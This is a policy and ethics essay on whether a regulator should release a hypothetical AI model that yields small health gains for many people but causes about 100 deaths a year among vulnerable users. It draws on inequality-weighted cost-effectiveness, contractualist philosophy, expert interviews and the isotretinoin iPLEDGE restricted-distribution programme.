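An AI regulator could not apply either government's formula directly to the invented model, because the gains and losses there are in years of life. The justification for the weights would also have to change, since a pound adds less to a rich person's life than to a poor person's, but a year in full health is presumably worth about as much to one person as to another. Giving extra weight to some people's years therefore rests on the moral view that people who have had less should have priority.

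Health economists put this view into numbers in distributional cost-effectiveness analysis. An ordinary analysis adds up the health that a programme produces. The distributional version estimates the effect on each group separately, for instance the richest and poorest fifths of the population, and gives more weight to the groups with less health. Robson, Harlass and Brück (2026), in *Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands*, set out the usual formula, which in its simplest form is:

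u(h) = h^(1−ε)/(1−ε), or ln h when ε = 1

Here h is the number of healthy years a person has over a lifetime, and u(h) is the value the analyst gives such a life. The parameter ε (epsilon) measures aversion to inequality. At ε = 0, a year counts the same for everyone. As ε rises, an extra year counts for less among people who already have many, and at very high values only the worst-off person matters. For small gains, a person with h₁ healthy years gets (h₂/h₁)^ε times the weight of a person with h₂, which is the same kind of formula as the Treasury's.

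Analysts can convert the result back into years by finding the equal level of health that would be as good as the actual, unequal distribution. If half the population has 62 healthy years and half has 74, the average is 68. At ε = 5.36, this distribution is only as good as everyone having 66.6 healthy years, so a society with that much aversion to inequality would give up 1.4 years of average health to close the gap. Analysts recommend the programme that raises this equal level the most.

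For the invented model, assume that everyone would otherwise have 70 healthy years and that the 100 people who die have only 20. The regulator then compares:

total gain = 100,000,000 × [u(70.0001) − u(70)]

total loss = 100 × [u(70) − u(20)]

At ε = 0 the gain is 10,000 healthy life-years and the loss 5,000, as before. At ε = 1 the gain is 142.9 and the loss 125.3, so releasing the model is still better, but only narrowly. At ε = 1.3 the gain is 39.9 and the loss 42.5, so the regulator would refuse. The decision changes just above ε = 1.2. The units change with ε, so each gain can be compared only with the loss at the same ε.

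The effect of ε is easier to see if each death is converted into healthy years gained by people who already have 70. A death counts as 50 such years at ε = 0, 88 at ε = 1 and 106 at ε = 1.3. At 100 years per death, the 100 deaths cancel out the 10,000 years gained, and above that they outweigh them. The first of the two invented panels put 2.5 times as much weight on a year lost through death, which is equivalent to an ε of about 1.5. The second panel's weighting is equivalent to an ε of about 0.35. If the first panel chose its weights partly because the victims end up so badly off, applying ε as well would count that concern twice.

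Because h covers a whole lifetime, the formula also favours the young. At ε = 1.3, each year lost by someone who dies with 20 healthy years instead of 70 counts about 2.1 times as much as a year gained at 70. For someone who dies with 65 healthy years, the figure is 1.05. A regulator worried about teenagers may welcome this, but the formula gives less protection to an older person in the same kind of crisis.

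### A mistake with large losses

Multiplying the whole loss by the weight for the victim's final position overstates the loss. At ε = 1, a year is worth 3.5 times (70/20) as much to someone with 20 healthy years as to someone with 70. Multiplying the 5,000 lost years by 3.5 gives 17,500, which exceeds the gain of 10,000, so an assessor who took this shortcut would refuse the model.

This is wrong because the weight of 3.5 applies only to the last of the lost years. Going from 70 healthy years to 69 counts as about 1.01 years, and going from 21 to 20 counts as about 3.4. The average over the whole fall is 1.75, so the correct weighted loss is about 8,770 years, and releasing the model comes out better. With the shortcut, the answer would change at an ε of about 0.55 instead of 1.2.

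The opposite shortcut, using the weight for the victim's starting position, is no better. Everyone starts at 70, so every lost year would get a weight of 1 and the loss would stay at 5,000 however much the regulator cared about inequality. Weights like the Treasury's work well for a small change in income because it barely alters how well off a household is, but a death changes a person's position so much that the assessor has to calculate u before and after it.

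### Judging people by their risks or by what happens to them

These calculations are ex post, meaning that they are based on what finally happens to people. The regulator could instead judge people's prospects ex ante, by the risks they face beforehand. For a vulnerable user, a 1 in 20,000 chance of losing 50 years is an expected loss of 0.0025 years, or about 22 hours. Ex ante, the model lowers the expected healthy years of 2 million people from 70 to 69.9975, and nobody is counted as falling to 20.

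| ε | Gain | Loss, ex post | Loss, ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 142.9 | 125.3 | 71.4 |
| 1.3 | 39.9 | 42.5 | 20.0 |

The ex ante loss stays at half the gain in every row. Someone who expects 22 hours less over a lifetime is hardly worse off than anyone else, so there is almost no inequality for the formula to correct. The regulator would need an ε of about 35,000 to refuse the model on this basis.

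People judge risks ex ante all the time, as when they drive to work or take a medicine that occasionally kills. Ex post weights can also block products that everyone has reason to want. Suppose the 2 million vulnerable users were the model's only users, and each gained 30 hours of healthy life from it against the expected loss of 22. Each could sensibly choose to use it, but at ε = 1 the weighted gain would be 97.8 and the weighted loss still 125.3, so a regulator judging ex post would refuse it to protect those same users.

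That argument does not apply to the invented model as it stands, because a vulnerable user's 53 minutes do not make up for the 22 hours. The ex ante total favours release only because the gains to everyone else are larger.

The case for judging ex post is that, with 2 million people at risk, the regulator can be nearly certain that many will die. If the risks are independent, the number of deaths will almost always fall between 70 and 130. The regulator doesn't know who will die, but it knows that roughly 100 people will have had only 20 healthy years.

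The ex ante total also depends on how much the company knows about its users. If a better test showed that all the risk fell on 1,000 people, each with a 1 in 10 chance of dying, the weighted loss at ε = 1.3 would rise slightly, from 5,000 healthy years to about 5,250. If the test could identify all 100 victims, the loss would rise to about 10,650, the same as the ex post figure, and the regulator would refuse a model it had been ready to approve. The number of deaths would be the same in every case, so a company could get a better result by not looking for the users most at risk. A defender of the ex ante view could reply that the knowledge makes a moral difference because a company that knows who is in danger can protect them, but this is a reason to require the company to look for those users.

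A regulator who judges the deaths ex post should judge the gains the same way. The invented model gives everyone the same tiny gain, but research often helps a few people a great deal. Suppose the 10,000 healthy life-years came instead from a new drug that gave 200 patients 70 healthy years each rather than 20. The gain would be worth exactly twice the loss at any ε, because the model would save two people from the same fate for each one it killed. Ex post weights make the invented model's losses outweigh its gains only because the gains are spread so thinly. An assessor who weighted the deaths heavily but recorded the new drug as a small average gain for the whole population would bias the result against release.

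Ex ante weights can also matter if vulnerable users are already worse off. Suppose long-standing mental illness meant that they could expect 60 healthy years instead of 70, with the same expected loss of 22 hours. Their losses would then outweigh the gains once ε exceeded about 4.5. Weights on people make a further loss count for more when someone has a history of poor health, whereas quality-adjusted life-years can make it count for less.

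For a product with millions of users, the ex post total is the better guide to what the regulator's decision will cause. The ex ante figures also matter because they can show whether a vulnerable user would have reason to accept the risk. In the invented model, vulnerable users would not, but this is clear only if the regulator reports that group's expected gain and loss separately, alongside the ex ante total.

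### What surveys say about inequality

Researchers have tried to find out how much inequality the public will accept. In *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016) estimated a median ε of 10.95 from 244 people's answers to an online survey. At that level, a health gain for the poorest fifth of the population counts six to seven times as much as the same gain for the richest fifth.

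The Dutch study by Robson and colleagues used a similar method. People chose between two health programmes for two groups, one starting with 74 healthy years and the other with 62. Programme A added seven years for the better-off group and three for the worse-off group. Programme B added three years for the better-off group, and its benefit to the worse-off group fell from eight years to two over seven questions. Someone who cared only about total health would switch from B to A when B's benefit to the worse-off group dropped below seven years. The median person switched between five and four, giving up about two and a half years of total health for a more equal result. This implies an ε of 5.36, which means a small gain for the worse-off group counts about 2.6 times as much as the same gain for the better-off group.

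The median trade-off was the same whether the researchers described the groups as rich and poor or gave no information about income. About half of the participants made the same trade-off in both cases. This matters for AI because users who are vulnerable due to age or mental illness may not be poor.

*Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US* (Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson, 2026) found a median of 9.1, but Americans disagreed sharply. About a third gave priority to the better-off group, while 41% would accept a smaller gain for the worse-off group to narrow the gap. Some of this disagreement may come from inattention. Of the 440 people with usable answers, 286 chose the same programme all seven times, which is also the quickest way to finish. Among those who took at least 15 minutes, the median was about 4.5.

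Many people also find these questions confusing. The American researchers could not use answers from 525 of their 965 participants, most of whom had switched back and forth or otherwise contradicted themselves. The Dutch team excluded 629 of 1,101 participants for failing checks of comprehension, speed or consistency.

Robson, O'Donnell and Van Ourti (2023), in *Aversion to Health Inequality*, used a different method that allows for mistakes in people's choices. They gave 337 people in Britain a series of budgets to divide among three imaginary patients, some of whom gained more health than others from the same spending. None of the participants simply maximised total health, but the estimates of ε were much lower, at 1.4 for everyone's choices analysed together and 3.2 for the median person. An earlier review of 15 British studies, *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in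 health*, found aversion to inequality in eight, none in two and mixed results in five, with estimates of ε from about 6 to 29.

The table applies some of these values ex post to the invented model. If a death counts as more than 100 healthy years, the result is refusal.

| ε | Where the value comes from | Healthy years that one death counts as | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No aversion to inequality | 50 | Release |
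| 1.4 | British experiment, all choices together | 114 | Refuse |
| 3.2 | British experiment, median person | 469 | Refuse |
| 5.36 | Dutch survey, median | About 3,800 | Refuse |
| 9.1 | US survey, median | About 220,000 | Refuse |

All the survey estimates lead to refusal, but the last figure is implausible. It implies that preventing one death is worth more than 3,000 lifetimes of 70 healthy years, if those years come as tiny gains to people who are already well off. The survey participants did not agree to that. They chose between programmes for groups with roughly 60 to 80 healthy years, and the formula extrapolates from their answers to a person left with 20. They were also choosing who should gain from a health programme, and they might think differently about deaths that a product causes.

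The surveys are reasonable evidence that most people would give up some total health for a fairer distribution, but weak evidence for any particular ε. If a regulator judges everyone ex ante from the same 70 years, the loss is still half the gain even at the American value of ε. For the invented model, the choice between the two viewpoints matters more than anything we could learn from the surveys.

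### Is the number arbitrary?

Experts do not agree on the exponent for income either, although economists have far more data on it. The Green Book uses 1.3 for distributional weights. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* gives the same quantity a value of 1.0 when working out how much a benefit is worth to people in a richer future, and cites estimates of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5. HM Treasury's *Technical Annexes Green Book Discount Rate Review* returns to the question. These numbers describe what money is worth to people, not how to share out years of life, so a regulator shouldn't use them as values of ε for the invented model. If it did, 1.0 would lead to release and 1.3 to refusal, which shows that a difference experts treat as normal can reverse the decision.

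Hammitt (2026) argues that more research won't remove the problem, because there is no objective way to compare one person's wellbeing with another's. Each method of estimating the weights relies on strong assumptions, so someone has to choose them by judgment.

Critics also worry that the weights let officials present a political choice as a calculation. The history of Circular A-4 gives this worry some support. Stuart Shapiro, a former White House regulatory analyst, writes in *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) that the 2023 changes, which went well beyond weights, generally made the analysis more favourable to regulation. The next administration withdrew them almost at once, and in October 2025 it told officials they need not quantify certain benefits of deregulation, such as "increases in the scope of private freedom". If each government sets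 the rules to suit its policies, a weighted total will convince only people who already agree with those policies.

But leaving the weights out still means choosing a value for ε, namely 0. That value treats a year lost by someone who dies young as no worse than a year's worth of minutes missed by people who live to old age. Hardly any of the survey participants held that view. An unweighted total does have the advantage of giving officials one fewer number to adjust. Those who want weights therefore need to stop officials from choosing ε after seeing the results, for example by having the legislature set a value or range in advance for all products.

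Some economists would rather maximise the unweighted total and then help the losers through taxes and benefits. This is a good argument against weights in many decisions about money, where the winners can compensate the losers. It fails for the 100 people who die, because nobody can give them back their 50 years. Some philosophers object to adding up such different gains and losses, whatever the weights.

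A regulator can also work backwards from the ε at which the decision changes, which the Green Book calls a switching value. For the invented model, it is about 1.2. Few legislators could say whether their own ε is above or below that, but a regulator can ask the same question in ordinary words. At the switching value, one death counts as much as 100 healthy years, or 53 minutes for each of a million people. Legislators should vote against release if they would give up those minutes to prevent the death, and for it otherwise.

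## Equity objections to adding up gains and losses

Asking legislators whether they would give up 53 minutes for each of a million people to prevent one death assumes that enough minutes could outweigh a death. Some philosophers reject that assumption. They think some gains and losses shouldn't be added together, so even a regulator who chose the weights with great care could go wrong.

### Small gains and a large loss

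Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, returns to a case he made well known in 1998. After an accident in a television transmitter room, a technician is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. His colleagues can stop the shocks only by interrupting a football match that many people are watching. If they simply add up pleasure and pain, a large enough audience will justify leaving him there until the match ends. Most people think his colleagues should free him at once, however large the audience.

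Scanlon's contractualism offers an explanation. It holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. People can object only on their own behalf, and in 1998 Scanlon weighed each objection against the strongest single objection on the other side. No viewer stands to lose nearly as much as the technician, so the size of the audience makes no difference.

The same comparison rules out the hypothetical model. If the regulator refuses it, each of 100 million people misses out on 53 minutes of healthy life a year, but if the regulator approves it, 100 people a year lose 50 years each. No individual's loss of 53 minutes comes close to a loss of 50 years, and that would still be true if a billion people gained.

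Scanlon now thinks he was wrong to rule out adding up people's claims altogether. Suppose a rescuer can reach either one stranger on a rock or five strangers on another before the tide covers both. All six have equally strong claims, so comparing them one by one gives the rescuer no reason to save the five. In his new account, the lone person has to consider everyone's reasons together. The claim of one of the five balances the lone person's claim, and the other four claims settle the choice in favor of the five. But this argument works only when the harms are equal. For unequal harms, we would need to know how many cases of paraplegia, for example, balance one death, and Scanlon knows of no satisfactory general method for working this out.

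He still would not count the viewers' enjoyment against the technician's pain, because he thinks reasons add up only if they are relevant to the decision. Their relevance depends on what people owe each other and on how much is at stake. When the television company picks a time for routine maintenance, it should count the viewers, because it has led them to expect the match. It need not count them when meeting their expectations would mean leaving a man in agony. By the same reasoning, an AI company could count its millions of users when it schedules an upgrade or chooses between two equally safe versions, but not when it decides whether to accept 100 deaths.

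Defenders of adding up gains and losses can reply that small gains accumulate within a single life. Scanlon accepts this about pollution, where each polluter may shorten a person's life by less than a minute but thousands of them together do serious damage. A regulator that refused 100 models like the invented one would deprive each person of more than three and a half days of healthy life a year, which is no longer trivial. But the risks would accumulate too. If the same 2 million people were vulnerable to all 100 models, each of them would face a 1 in 200 chance of dying from those models every year.

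### Which claims can be added together

A better reply is that research often helps a few people a great deal, and refusing to add up large gains leads to implausible results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* reproduces a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a large group of people will all die at 30 without help. One option lets a single person live to 70. The other lets that person and a million others live to 35. Comparing people one by one favours the first option, because nobody else has more than five years at stake. Parfit thought this conclusion clearly wrong.

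Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, defends a position between adding up all claims and adding up none. On this view, a person's claim to help is stronger the more they would gain from it and the worse off they would be without it. The regulator should satisfy the greatest total of claims, but may count only those that are strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim.

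To find out which claims are strong enough, Voorhoeve asks when people may put their own interests before a stranger's. Morality lets people favour themselves to some extent, so someone with a treatment that could either prevent his own paraplegia or save a stranger's life may use it on himself. Enough cases of paraplegia can therefore outweigh a death. But nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a mild headache, so headaches never count against a death, however many there are. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014) applies the same principle to people who would otherwise be permanently bedridden.

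In Voorhoeve's view, no number of people gaining 53 minutes each would outweigh one death. This differs from giving extra weight to the worse-off, under which such gains for about 2.2 billion people would outweigh the death even at an inequality aversion (ε) of 9.1, the highest value in the surveys applied to the invented model.

Many people seem to share his judgments. In an online survey of 532 people, 64% said enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a death but no number of headaches could. Another 31% said neither could, and 4% said both could. Voorhoeve warns that the sample, mostly philosophers and philosophy students, is not representative.

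The invented model fails his test, because nobody could decently keep 53 minutes of health rather than save a stranger's life. But in the variation where a new drug gives 200 patients 50 more years each, the patients' claims are as strong as those of the 100 people who die, and there are twice as many patients. If the release were delayed by a year, 200 patients would die. They matter as much as the model's victims, even though their families would probably never know that an earlier release could have saved them.

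Between these cases, the test is less helpful. If the gain were one healthy month for each of 120,000 people, the total would again be 10,000 years, but it is hard to say whether someone could decently keep a month rather than save a stranger's life. Critics also complain that Voorhoeve designed the test to produce the answers he wanted. He replies that we should judge moral principles partly by whether they fit our confident judgments about cases, and that putting oneself in each person's position supports the test independently of those judgments. The vague boundary is a weakness, but the test addresses whether anyone gains enough to justify a death, which a regulator needs to know and cannot learn from a total of 10,000 healthy years.

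Even a drug that saves 200 lives may not justify the 100 deaths, because drug researchers can use a model that teenagers can't access. In the technician's case, by contrast, his colleagues could keep the match on air only by leaving him in pain.

### Justifying a risk to each person beforehand

These arguments treat the model's victims as people who lose 50 years, but beforehand each vulnerable user faces only a 1 in 20,000 chance of that loss. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) developed *ex ante* contractualism, in which a decision has to be justifiable to each person by the risks they face beforehand.

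In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) explains Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a permanently paralysed leg. A second would give each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 would die. For one child, Ann, Rüger rates a life in full health at 10, a life with a paralysed leg at 8, and death at 0. The first vaccine gives Ann 8 and the second gives her an expected 9.99, so anyone who cared only about Ann would choose the second. The same is true of every other child. If a child dies, the doctors can honestly tell the parents that they did what was best for that child, given what they knew.

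Frick rejects a third vaccine that cures 999,000 children but is certain to fail for 1,000 whom the doctors can already identify. The number of deaths is about the same, but the doctors could not tell those 1,000 children that this vaccine was their best chance.

The doctors' justification does not apply to the invented model. Each vulnerable user expects to lose about 22 hours and gain at most 53 minutes, so the regulator cannot say that release is in that person's interest. The vulnerable user's net loss is about 24 times the 53 minutes that everyone else has at stake, so under Frick's method the regulator would refuse release. An ex ante total favours release only because it adds up 100 million small gains, which contractualists of this kind do not allow. If each vulnerable user instead gained 30 hours from the model, everyone could expect to be better off and Frick's method would allow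 release.

Rüger objects that Frick's method makes the right choice depend too much on what the person choosing knows. In his example, a villain has locked 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, and a bystander must choose where he shoots. A shot at the one weak box will kill the person inside. Shots at the other 25 will only crack the glass and disfigure the people inside, whose well-being Rüger then rates at 9.5 out of 10. If the bystander can see that a hostage called Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists agree that the bystander should choose the other boxes. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected well-being is about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the rest. Under Frick's method, the bystander should then let someone die. Rüger sees no reason why opaque glass should make the death acceptable.

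The same problem arises with AI and medical research. Suppose a model would save one known patient from losing 50 years of life, but would kill 100 unidentified people among its 2 million users. If each death also costs 50 years, each user's expected loss is about 22 hours. Comparing prospects one person at a time therefore favours release, even though 100 people would die to save one. Saving identifiable patients through research is a good reason to release a model, but the regulator still has to count the people the model would kill.

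Rüger therefore prefers an amended ex post approach, which rules out the invented model and the one that saves a single patient. Without the amendment, the approach would also rule out driving, because traffic in a large city is certain to kill someone, and nobody would lose as much by giving up driving as that person does.

Some contractualists combine the two approaches, partly because of a pair of cases from the philosopher Frances Kamm. Many people would let a city's ambulances speed if this saved five patients for every pedestrian it killed. Far fewer would forbid a driver to brake for a pedestrian in the road, even if the delay would kill the five patients inside. The city can justify speeding to everyone in advance, but it cannot justify a ban on braking to the person in front of the ambulance. An AI company may be in a similar position. It might defend a general rule about how its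 model answers questions by citing the benefits to all users, but those benefits no longer justify carrying on as before once its system has detected that a particular user is in danger.

### A fair share of the benefits

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson considers the whole practice that creates a risk rather than a single decision. He starts from the idea that people have a right not to be put at risk by others. Others may override this right only if the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Driving can pass this test, since most people who might die in traffic also travel by road and buy goods delivered by lorry.

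The invented model seems to fail because vulnerable users lose far more than they gain, but much depends on whether the same people are vulnerable all their lives. If everyone lived with the model for 50 years and was vulnerable for one of them, 2 million people in 100 million would be vulnerable at any time, as in the example. Over a lifetime, each person would gain about 44 hours and face an expected loss of 22, so the practice would work to everyone's advantage. If the same 2 million people were vulnerable every year, they would bear all the losses and get only 2% of the gains.

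Everyone goes through the vulnerability of being a teenager for a few years, but only some people have a severe mental illness, and it can last for decades. A company can therefore pass Hansson's test more easily when the risk comes with age than when it comes with long-term illness.

A company could also try to pass by defining the practice more broadly, and with a broad enough definition, almost any risk would pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who wants nothing to do with air travel but lives under a flight path that nobody consulted him about. One possible answer to his complaint is that he too benefits from living in a society where people may pursue their own goals, even if this puts others at slight risk. Similarly, an AI company could claim that a vulnerable teenager shares in the benefits of everything AI has achieved. An assessor should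 count only benefits that would be lost if this particular risk were not taken, and should check that the people at risk receive them.

### Possible and actual compensation

Another answer to Jeb is to pay him if he gets hurt. Many economists support a policy if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead. This is called the Kaldor–Hicks test, and it doesn't require the winners to actually pay anyone. The invented model passes in the sense that its gains are twice its losses, but passing doesn't help the people who lose.

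Endörfer (2025) argues in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that actually paying compensation matters most when one group gets the benefits and another bears the risk. In his version of the case, Jeb loses his left arm to falling debris. Ten million people live under flight paths without benefiting from air travel, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury, so about ten will be injured this way.

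Endörfer's callousness objection is that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why anyone owes Jeb compensation for his arm. If £1 million would make up for the loss, £1 would make up for a one-in-a-million risk of it. The airlines could pay each of the ten million people £1 in advance and owe Jeb nothing more. They would spend £10 million, the same as if they paid £1 million to each of the ten people injured, but Jeb would lose his arm and receive only £1. If the regulator judges by what finally happens to people, it has to consider Jeb's whole loss, and compensation can help justify the risk by reducing that loss.

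A fund could work this way for some harms from AI. The United States taxes each dose of many vaccines and uses the money to pay people injured by them, without requiring proof that the manufacturer was at fault. Claims are easier to settle when doctors can recognise the injury and link it to the vaccine. A fund for chatbot users would have to decide whether a model contributed to a mental breakdown that may have had many causes. It could pay for treatment and support families, but it could not compensate someone who had died.

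The winners could instead try to prevent as many deaths as the model causes. The invented model's vulnerable users lose 5,000 healthy years and gain at most 200, leaving a shortfall of 4,800. The company could make this up by paying for crisis care that prevents 96 deaths a year among them, provided the care would not have existed otherwise. The group would then be no worse off on average, although some people would still die because of the model. An assessor should give credit for such care only if the company has committed the money and has evidence that the care works.

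### What experts in AI and mental health think

The same disagreement appears among people who design and assess AI for mental well-being. Cooper and colleagues interviewed 24 experts, 11 of them in technology and design, seven in ethics and policy, and six in clinical work or research. The experts disagreed on several issues, including whether benefits for many users can justify severe safety risks for a few.

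Most of those with backgrounds in medicine, health policy and health technology said yes. They compared such a tool to a breakthrough drug that can cure a severe, otherwise untreatable mental illness but may kill a few patients, and they expected the makers to explain the risk clearly. A psychiatric nurse practitioner gave the example of lamotrigine, a drug for bipolar disorder that, by the nurse's estimate, causes a severe and sometimes deadly skin reaction in about one patient in 1,000. The nurse discusses this risk with patients, some of whom may prefer it to going without treatment. A clinical psychologist added that reluctance to accept such risks had held back progress in mental health, whereas cancer researchers explain the risks and let patients choose.

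The interviewees with strong reservations came mainly from ethics and human-centred design. They doubted that a regulator should weigh benefits and harms only across the whole population. One researcher brought up the teenager whose death a lawsuit blames on Character.AI, and asked "is that the best we can do?" about an approach that accepts such a death because most users are fine.

The lamotrigine example supports the invented model less than it first appears to. Although the drug's chance of causing a serious skin reaction is 20 times the model's risk of death, not every such reaction is fatal, and the patient who accepts the risk also hopes to benefit from the drug, has a prescriber to explain it, and can stop taking it. The experts who said yes were also considering tools with proven benefits for mental health, if such tools exist. Their answer does not commit them to accepting a teenager's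 death in return for a mathematical proof or slightly better health for strangers.

The study also cannot show how common either view is. The sample was small, the researchers recruited partly through their own professional networks, and they analysed only US regulation. They suggest that rights could set limits that no benefit may override, but they do not specify which rights or which limits.

### Voice, consent and access

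Cooper and colleagues deliberately interviewed no patients or users, because they wanted to know how designers should deal with harms that nobody can yet observe fully, and asking users about their experiences would not have answered that. As a result, the people who might die had no part in a debate about acceptable deaths. A regulator that sets weights through a panel of experts repeats the problem. It could appoint people who have lived through a mental health crisis, and teenagers or their parents, to the panel as voting members. They would not all want the same thing, since some will fear the model and others will depend on it, but their presence would make it harder for the other members to overlook either group.

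Consent raises another difficulty. Most of the experts thought that adults are responsible for how they use a tool, including overuse and misuse, if its makers give honest and complete information. Others had reservations, and one doubted that a label would change anyone's behaviour, because people eat biscuits and crisps with the nutrition facts in front of them.

Scanlon's account of responsibility helps to show when a warning is enough. In his example, city officials have to remove hazardous waste, and they warn everyone to stay indoors. A curious resident climbs over the barriers and damages her lungs. The officials have not wronged her if they gave her a good enough opportunity to avoid the danger. A warning alone may not be enough, because the opportunity has to be one that a person in her situation has reason to value.

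A warning may not give a 14-year-old or someone in acute distress that opportunity. Consent is also no defence when the victim is not a user, as in most of the incidents Li and colleagues collected. Someone whose face appears in fake pornography never saw a warning or accepted any terms. Li and colleagues argue that such cases undermine the assumptions about accountability in many plans for governing AI.

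People at risk may also be the last to benefit. Clinicians and specialists in responsible AI told Cooper and colleagues that fair access is part of what makes a treatment-like tool safe and effective, and several would not call a tool safe or effective if it worked only for some groups. They worried that patients without access to the technology may fall further behind. The benefits of research will also come too late for some people, since a person who dies this year will never take a drug that arrives in ten years.

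Fair access is a reason to spread the benefits, but it can also be misused to justify withholding them. If a regulator kept a useful medical model from everyone until the poorest patients could use it, richer patients would lose its benefits and the poorest would gain nothing. The regulator would do better to allow the model on condition that the company pays for wider access and shows results by a set date.

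### When protection takes help away

Restricting chatbots to protect vulnerable people can also harm them. The United States has a severe shortage of mental health professionals, and a chatbot may be the only help available to someone at night or on a waiting list. The evidence that chatbots relieve depression is modest and short-term, but a regulator that ignored it would be considering only how chatbots might harm vulnerable people.

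The invented model's 100 extra deaths could be the difference between 300 deaths it causes and 200 it prevents. Keeping it away from vulnerable users would then save 300 people and leave 200 others to die. Those 200 would have the same objection to a refusal as the 300 have to a release, and neither group could claim to be more vulnerable. Because the harms are equal, even Scanlon's revised theory lets the regulator compare the number of people in each group, which favours refusal. If the figures were reversed, the comparison would favour release, and a regulator that refused the model to protect vulnerable people would cause 100 more of them to die each year.

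The objections to adding up gains and losses rule out using small gains to other people to settle a question about the lives of vulnerable people on both sides. Answering that question still requires evidence about the deaths that AI models cause and prevent.

### Tests to apply alongside the sum

An assessor can turn these arguments into six questions. The answers for the invented model show how much a favourable total can leave out.

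| Test | Question | Answer for the invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each gain | Could someone decently keep this gain rather than save a stranger from the harm? | No, because each person gains only 53 minutes a year |
| Prospects of each group | Can the people at risk expect to gain more than they lose over a lifetime? | Only if vulnerability is a phase that everyone goes through |
| Necessity | Would the benefit disappear if the company protected the people at risk? | Unknown, because the only options are release and refusal |
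| Compensation | Who will pay for the harm, and has anyone committed the money? | No one |
| Consent and voice | Could the people at risk have avoided the harm, and did any of them help to decide? | Unknown |
| Lost help | How many deaths would protection cause among the people it is meant to help? | Unknown, because 100 is only the net figure |

A failed test should not always block a product. Driving does badly on the size of each gain, since no single journey is worth a life, but it passes on people's lifetime prospects. If a model fails on both the size of each gain and the prospects of the people at risk, its company is asking those people to risk their lives so that others can have a little more of something they already have, and a favourable total is not enough to justify that to them.

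For real models, whether the harm is necessary for the benefits is likely to matter most. If a company can protect the people at risk and still keep nearly all of the research gain, the regulator does not have to decide how many small gains are worth a life.

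## Changing or restricting the product for vulnerable users

A company can try to protect the people at risk without withdrawing a model from everyone else. One approach is differentiated deployment, which means giving different groups of users different versions of a model or different access to it. A company can reserve a capability for professionals it has vetted, or it can keep the model available to the general public while giving vulnerable users a modified version or no access. Drug regulators have long restricted a few medicines in the second way, and harm still occurs under even their strictest programmes.

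### Isotretinoin and thalidomide

Isotretinoin is a highly effective treatment for severe acne, but it can cause life-threatening birth defects if a patient takes it during pregnancy, even briefly. In the United States, patients can get it only through a safety programme called iPLEDGE. The FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Isotretinoin Products* (2023), a briefing for the agency's advisers, describes iPLEDGE as the largest programme of its kind, with more than 300,000 new patients a year.

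Doctors, pharmacies and patients must all register. Patients who can become pregnant need two negative pregnancy tests at least 19 days apart before they start, and another before each month's supply. They must use two forms of contraception or commit to abstinence, and answer questions every month to show that they understand the risk. The pharmacist may hand over the capsules only after the system issues an authorisation number.

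Pharmacists almost always follow this rule. Between 2017 and 2021, they dispensed at most two prescriptions in 10,000 without authorisation. But in each of the five reporting periods, the programme's registry recorded between 182 and 189 pregnancies, at least 169 of them exposed to the drug. This is just under one pregnancy per 1,000 patients who could become pregnant. The tests caught another 20 to 48 pregnancies per period before treatment began. Most of the women in the registry conceived while already taking isotretinoin, so no check at the start could have prevented the exposure. Some had not used two methods of contraception, some had not managed to abstain, and for others the contraception failed.

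Canada relies on education and written consent, and has no system to check whether patients follow the rules. *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability* describes a study of 59,271 Canadian patients that found 3.1 to 6.2 pregnancies per 1,000 during treatment, several times the American rate. The isotretinoin manufacturers' group, IPMG, gives a higher Canadian figure in its *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) FDA Advisory Committee Briefing Document* (2023), but that figure seems to come from a longer follow-up that included pregnancies after treatment.

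The American rate may be too low, because the registry depends partly on doctors and patients to report pregnancies. A study of 9,912 courses of treatment at the health care provider Kaiser Permanente, from the years before and after iPLEDGE began, found 29 exposed pregnancies, or almost three per 1,000. According to *Isotretinoin; A review on the Utilization Pattern in Pregnancy*, the risk there fell significantly under iPLEDGE compared with the programme it replaced. *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment* cites data that point to no significant reduction, and gives the usual rate under iPLEDGE as three to five per 1,000. Restricted distribution probably prevents some exposures, but it is unclear how many more it prevents than good advice would.

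The programme also burdens people it does not protect. Doctors had to log a counselling session every month even for patients who could not become pregnant, and most of those patients' refused prescriptions were due to missing paperwork. Among patients who could become pregnant, 15% to 20% missed the seven-day window for collecting their first prescription and had to wait at least 19 days from their last test to take another. Over almost five years, these waits led to the detection of 12 pregnancies, so the rule delayed thousands of patients for each one. After its advisers met in 2023, the FDA agreed to five changes that eased the burden, including looser rules on pregnancy tests, according to Citeline's *Isotretinoin REMS Modifications Show How Advisory Panel Can Push FDA*.

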